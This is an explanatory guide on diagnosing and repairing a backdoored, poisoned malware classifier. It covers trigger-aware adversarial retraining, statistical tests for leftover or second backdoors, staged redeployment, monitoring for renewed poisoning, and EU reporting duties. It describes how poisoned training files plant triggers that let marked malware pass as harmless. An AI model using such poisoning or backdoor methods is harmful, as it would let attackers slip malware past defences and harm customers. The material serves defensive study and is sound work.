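In step 4, the company can include the known trigger among the changes that the classifier has to withstand. If $P(x)$ is the set of padded versions of a malicious file $x$, and $T(x)$ is the set of versions that carry the trigger, the inner search becomes

$$\max_{x' \in P(x)\,\cup\, T(x)} L(\theta,\, x',\, \text{malicious})$$

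The classifier then learns from marked malware with the correct label, which counteracts any poison that the search missed. The company also needs harmless files with padding and with the trigger's properties, or false alarms will increase.

Reversing the order would waste the adversarial training, the most compute-intensive step, because the company would have to repeat it after removing the poison. The main exception is when nobody can find the poison. Weng and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger, worked better on adversarially trained networks. With an elaborate watermark as the trigger, attack success on CIFAR-10 after repair was 1.2% for an adversarially trained network, compared with 39.3% for an ordinarily trained one. That comparison has the same flaw as the one in step 1, and Neural Cleanse suits models with many classes better than a malware classifier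 with two.

### When robustness is worth its price

Cleansing usually reduces accuracy only slightly, so a company that has found poison hardly needs to weigh the benefit against the loss. Adversarial retraining improves the model's results on attacked inputs but makes it worse on ordinary ones, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common the attacks are.

Let $q$ be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, $c$ the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, and $g$ the gain on altered ones. If a missed attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, retraining pays when

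$$q\,k\,g > (1-q)\,c \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{c}{c + k\,g}$$

Suppose retraining lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 40 on altered ones. If all errors are equally harmful, retraining is worthwhile when altered inputs make up more than $0.05/0.45$, or about 11%, of traffic. If a missed attack is 50 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold drops to $0.05/20.05$, or about 0.25%.

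At a million inputs a day, of which 1% are attacks, the retrained model would stop 4,000 more attacks and make 49,500 more ordinary errors each day. Retraining is a bad choice if a missed attack is only as harmful as an ordinary error. It is clearly the better choice if a missed attack is 50 times as harmful, because stopping 4,000 attacks then prevents as much harm as avoiding 200,000 ordinary errors.

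Weng and colleagues' results show how much the threshold can vary between tasks. The thresholds below come from applying the formula to their networks' accuracy before and after adversarial training.

| Images | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 points | 93.4 points | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.7 points | 48.9 points | 18% | 0.44% |
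| ImageNet | 16.9 points | 18.3 points | 48% | 1.8% |

The ratio $k$ depends on the application. The malware company can't accept 5 points more false alarms, so it would set the retrained classifier to raise as few as before, and the classifier would miss more ordinary malware instead. Ordinary ransomware harms a customer about as much as padded ransomware, so $k$ is close to 1, and $q$ is the share of malware that is padded, not the share of all files. In the invented case, the company should retrain if more than about 11% of the malware it receives is padded. For a bank whose model approves payments, an ordinary error may only mean a phone call to a customer, so a ratio of 50 or more is plausible.

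The gain is also harder to predict than the loss, because it shrinks if attackers switch to a trick that the training didn't cover, whereas the loss occurs whatever they do. If the gain fell from 40 points to 10, the threshold at 50 to 1 would rise from 0.25% to about 1%. The share of attacks can also change, since criminals may copy a trick that works and abandon one that stops working.

An operator can use different models for different files. If attacks make up 1% of all files but 20% of attachments from unknown senders, the operator could use the hardened classifier for those attachments and the ordinary one for the rest. Attackers may then move to a less protected route, so the operator has to keep measuring what share of files on each route are attacks.

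## Testing the repaired model and watching it in service

Suppose the malware company has deleted the 500 poisoned files, closed the accounts that supplied them and trained version 15. It needs evidence that the backdoor no longer works and that the repair hasn't broken anything else. It should write down the pass marks before it runs any test, and repair the model without using the test files. It should run the quickest tests first, so a failed repair goes back to the engineers early.

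### The inputs from the incident

The company first tests version 15 on the ransomware that reached the customer and any other captured files. If version 15 still classifies them as harmless, the repair has failed. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because a few verdicts can change for many reasons, including the random choices in training.

Testing the repaired model on the 500 poisoned training files can't show whether the backdoor is gone, because a sound classifier and a backdoored one should both classify them as harmless. Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that the correct result on removed examples depends on what was removed. If a developer removes an entire class, a properly retrained model should fail on it. If the developer removes random clean examples, the model should do about as well on them as before. If the original model already misclassified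 the examples, nobody can predict the result.

### Fresh malware with the known trigger

The company then takes 300 malicious programs that it has never used in training, adds the trigger to each, and counts how many pass as harmless. Suppose none do. If each program had the same independent chance $p$ of getting through, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%. For $n$ inputs it is

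$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 inputs the bound is 0.99%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Every failure raises it:

| Successful attacks out of 300 | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 5.2% |

In the running example, even the unpoisoned classifier missed 2% of malware, so version 15 should miss about six of the 300. Six misses are consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 4%, which could include a weak remnant of the backdoor. With 60 misses out of 3,000, the upper bound on the true rate drops to about 2.5%.

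A classifier that misses 2% of malware would catch all 300 programs only about once in 430 tests. If version 15 misses none, the more likely explanation is that it has learned to treat the trigger itself as a sign of malware, which can happen if the company trained it on marked malware. The company should therefore also test harmless programs that share the trigger's properties.

The formula assumes independent inputs. If the 300 programs come from 30 malware families, and members of a family always get the same verdict, the company has only 30 independent inputs. Zero misses would then give a bound of 9.5%.

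Repeated testing also weakens the result. Suppose an attack still succeeds on 1% of inputs after a repair. There is a 5% chance that it will fail on all 300 inputs in a test. If the company tries ten such repairs, each on fresh inputs, there is a 40% chance that the attack will fail on every input in at least one test. The company should develop repairs on one set of files and save another for a single final test.

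Some of the test files should carry altered versions of the trigger, since a small change can reactivate a dormant backdoor. After targeted poisoning, there may be no trigger to copy, only one misclassified file. The company could train ten copies of the repaired model and check the file on each, but ten correct classifications would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in four training runs.

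### How a repair can miss a second trigger

Suppose the attacker had planted two sets of 500 files, one with the combination of properties A and the other with an unrelated combination B. The company traced its mistake to A, deleted the 500 files with that combination and retrained the model. The invented figures show how often marked malware passes as harmless.

| Trigger on the malware | Version 14 | Version 15 | Never-poisoned model |
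|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The company can run only the test in the top row, because it doesn't know that trigger B exists. Version 15 passes that test but still has a working backdoor. Testing more files with trigger A would make the estimate for A more precise but provide no information about B.

If a share $w$ of the attacker's malware carries B, the overall success rate is

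$$p = (1-w)\,p_A + w\,p_B$$

Even if tests show that $p_A$ is at most 1%, $p_B$ could still be anything up to 100%. If $w$ is one half, the overall rate could be as high as 50.5%. An attacker who notices that A has stopped working will presumably use only B.

A rehearsal can provide some indirect evidence about whether the repair worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend judging unlearning methods by deliberately planting poison and checking whether its effect disappears. The malware company could adapt this by planting two backdoors in a copy of its cleansed data, telling the investigators about only one, and having them run the whole repair. If the second backdoor survives, the real repair could easily have missed one too. If the investigators remove both, the company's screening can catch an unreported backdoor of that kind, but an attacker may have used a kind that its engineers didn't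 think of.

### Other attacks, including adaptive ones

The company should also test the model against attacks that played no part in the incident, such as padding and other evasion methods, and search for unknown triggers. Removing poison shouldn't change robust accuracy much, so a large drop suggests that the repair damaged the model. If the incident was evasion, robust accuracy should rise, and the company should check whether it rose only against the evasion method included in the training data.

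The company needs a separate sample for each kind of attack. If ten kinds all fail 300 times out of 300, the company has a 1% upper bound on each kind's success rate, but the chance that at least one of those bounds is wrong could again be as high as 40%. Testing about 530 inputs of each kind, with every attack failing, would reduce that chance to 5%.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to adaptive attacks, because the attacker searches for an input that works instead of drawing one at random. A pass shows that a particular team failed with a stated level of access and budget, such as 10,000 queries per file. It can't be used to estimate how often a better team would succeed. Since adaptive attacks beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, the testers should know exactly how the repair works. They also shouldn't be the people who built it.

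### Accuracy on ordinary files, by subgroup

A repair can seriously damage accuracy on a small group of inputs while barely changing overall clean accuracy. If accuracy falls from 98% to 88% on a kind of software that makes up 1% of the test set, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Repairs that delete neurons or shrink weights are especially likely to cause this damage, as is deleting all the data from one supplier if that supplier provided most of the examples of some type of program.

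The company should therefore report misses and false alarms separately for each file type, language, software source and malware family. It can conclude less from small groups. If version 15 raises no false alarms on 100 harmless accounting programs, its false alarm rate for such programs could still be almost 3%. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 such programs without a false alarm.

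Passing the test shows that the repaired model still works on ordinary files like those in the test set. It is not evidence that the backdoor is gone, because version 14 had the backdoor and would have passed too.

### Comparison with a reference model

Many of these results are hard to interpret without a sound model to compare them with. The company can train one on data it trusts, such as the files it collected before 10 March. This reference model may be too old or too small to protect customers, but the company can still use it to measure how often a model without this poison misses marked malware.

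Both models should classify the same files, so that the company can count the files that only one of them gets wrong. Suppose version 15 alone misses 12 marked programs and the reference alone misses 2. If the models were equally good, each of those 14 files would be equally likely to be missed by either one, and a split of 12 to 2 or worse against version 15 would occur about 0.65% of the time, so the company should treat the repair as failed. A split of 4 to 1 or worse would occur 19% of the time, so a 4 to 1 result would not be enough to show that the repair had failed.

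When the two models agree on the test files, version 15 behaves on those files like a model without the known poison. The models can still share a fault. An older undiscovered backdoor may be in both sets of data, and most evasion tricks would probably fool both models. The owner of a large language model may have no reference model, because training one would use the computation that the repair was meant to save.

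### Returning to service in stages

The company should first run version 15 beside the system that replaced the classifier during containment. Version 15 classifies every incoming file and the company records its verdicts, but only the replacement system blocks files. This is harder with an agent, because two agents shouldn't both send the same email. The repaired agent needs simulated tools that record its actions without carrying them out.

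This stage should cover all traffic, because attacks are rare. Suppose version 15 classifies a million files a day, and ten of them carry trigger B. The reference model might flag 2,000 files as malicious that version 15 classifies as harmless, mostly because the reference model is older. Analysts can't examine them all, but if they group the files by shared properties, ten with the same rare combination should stand out. This is one of the few ways to find an unknown trigger before it does harm, but it works only if the attacker is using the trigger at the time.

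Next, version 15 takes over for 1% of customers. They send about 10,000 files a day, so a file with trigger B would turn up about once in ten days. The small release is therefore a poor test for backdoors, but a good one for false alarms, speed and complaints.

At a normal false alarm rate of 0.1%, the company would expect 30 false alarms from this group in three days, so it could set a limit of 45. A sound model would reach that limit by chance less than 1% of the time, while a model with twice the normal rate would reach it about 98% of the time. If version 15 stays below the limit, the company can release it to 10% of customers, then half, then everyone.

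The company should set the other criteria for rollback in advance, before anyone is under pressure to keep the release on schedule. These might include any confirmed infection by malware with a known trigger, or a miss rate clearly above the reference model's. Most release systems return to the previous version by default, which here would be version 14, and that version has the backdoor. The company should therefore block versions 13 and 14 and set the system to restore version 12 or the temporary substitute.

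### Before automatic updates resume

Because a repaired model can relearn its old backdoor from a few new poisoned examples, every update has to pass these checks:

1. Hold new files for a fixed period, such as 30 days, before training on them. This gives antivirus engines time to correct labels and investigators time to notice a suspicious batch.
2. Limit how many files one account can contribute. With a limit of ten a month, an attacker who wants to plant 500 files in one month needs 50 accounts.
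3. Screen the batch, then train one candidate with it and another without it. If only the candidate with the batch misses more marked malware, somebody should examine the batch.
4. Run the saved attack tests on the new version, including those from earlier incidents.
5. Release the new version in the same stages as the repaired one.

Holding files back means the classifier learns about new malware a month late. The company can use hand-written rules for new threats during that month. An attacker with enough accounts and patience can still get through the first two checks.

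### Signs that the attack has returned

The saved attack files are also useful between updates. The company can send them through the live service every day, which would reveal that somebody had restored the wrong version by mistake. Other signals need more interpretation:

| Signal | Attack it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marked malware passes more often after an update | The model has relearned the backdoor | Chance variation between training runs |
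| Several missed files share a rare combination of properties | A second trigger | Programs built with the same tool |
| Many near-identical files arrive within days | New poisoning | A software firm has released many versions |
| One account submits hundreds of slightly changed copies of a file | A search for an evasive version | A developer is testing a program |
| The share of padded malware among missed files rises | Evasion | A popular packing tool has changed |

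A fall in overall accuracy doesn't prove that someone has attacked the model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unintended changes in a model's outputs can have adversarial or natural causes, and that either kind can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. When such a change appears, the company can repeat the retraining comparison it used for the original diagnosis.

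### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If adversarial retraining lowers accuracy below the declared level, the provider would presumably have to revise the instructions. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate, so providers have to choose and defend their own.

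The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, sorting job applications, remote biometric identification and safety components in transport. Malware scanners aren't among the examples, so the company's ordinary product probably doesn't count as high-risk.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Article 15 duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

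Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Retraining the same model on cleaned data seems unlikely to count as a significant design change, but replacing it with a different, hardened model might.

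Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Finding poison in a training set isn't enough by itself, because the definition depends on the harm that results. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
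| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

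The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. It should therefore notify them before experimenting with the weights, and keep an untouched copy of the compromised model. Most reports go to national market surveillance authorities. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office instead receives reports for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can also order these providers to retain data and documents.

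Sources disagree about when reporting starts. *Article 73*, on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028. They disagree because the Omnibus postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk but doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. The central bank's reading makes more sense in practice, since the reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems and has little to apply to before the classification rules take effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also doesn't list incident reporting for high-risk systems among the rules enforceable since August 2026.

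Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents to the Commission, as Foo (2025) reported for Reuters in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*. The rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026, according to the Commission's timeline.

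For the malware company, the more urgent law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software products generally. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. A backdoor that criminals are using to get ransomware past a scanner plausibly counts as an actively exploited vulnerability, so the company may have to send its first warning before it knows whether the cause was poisoning or evasion.
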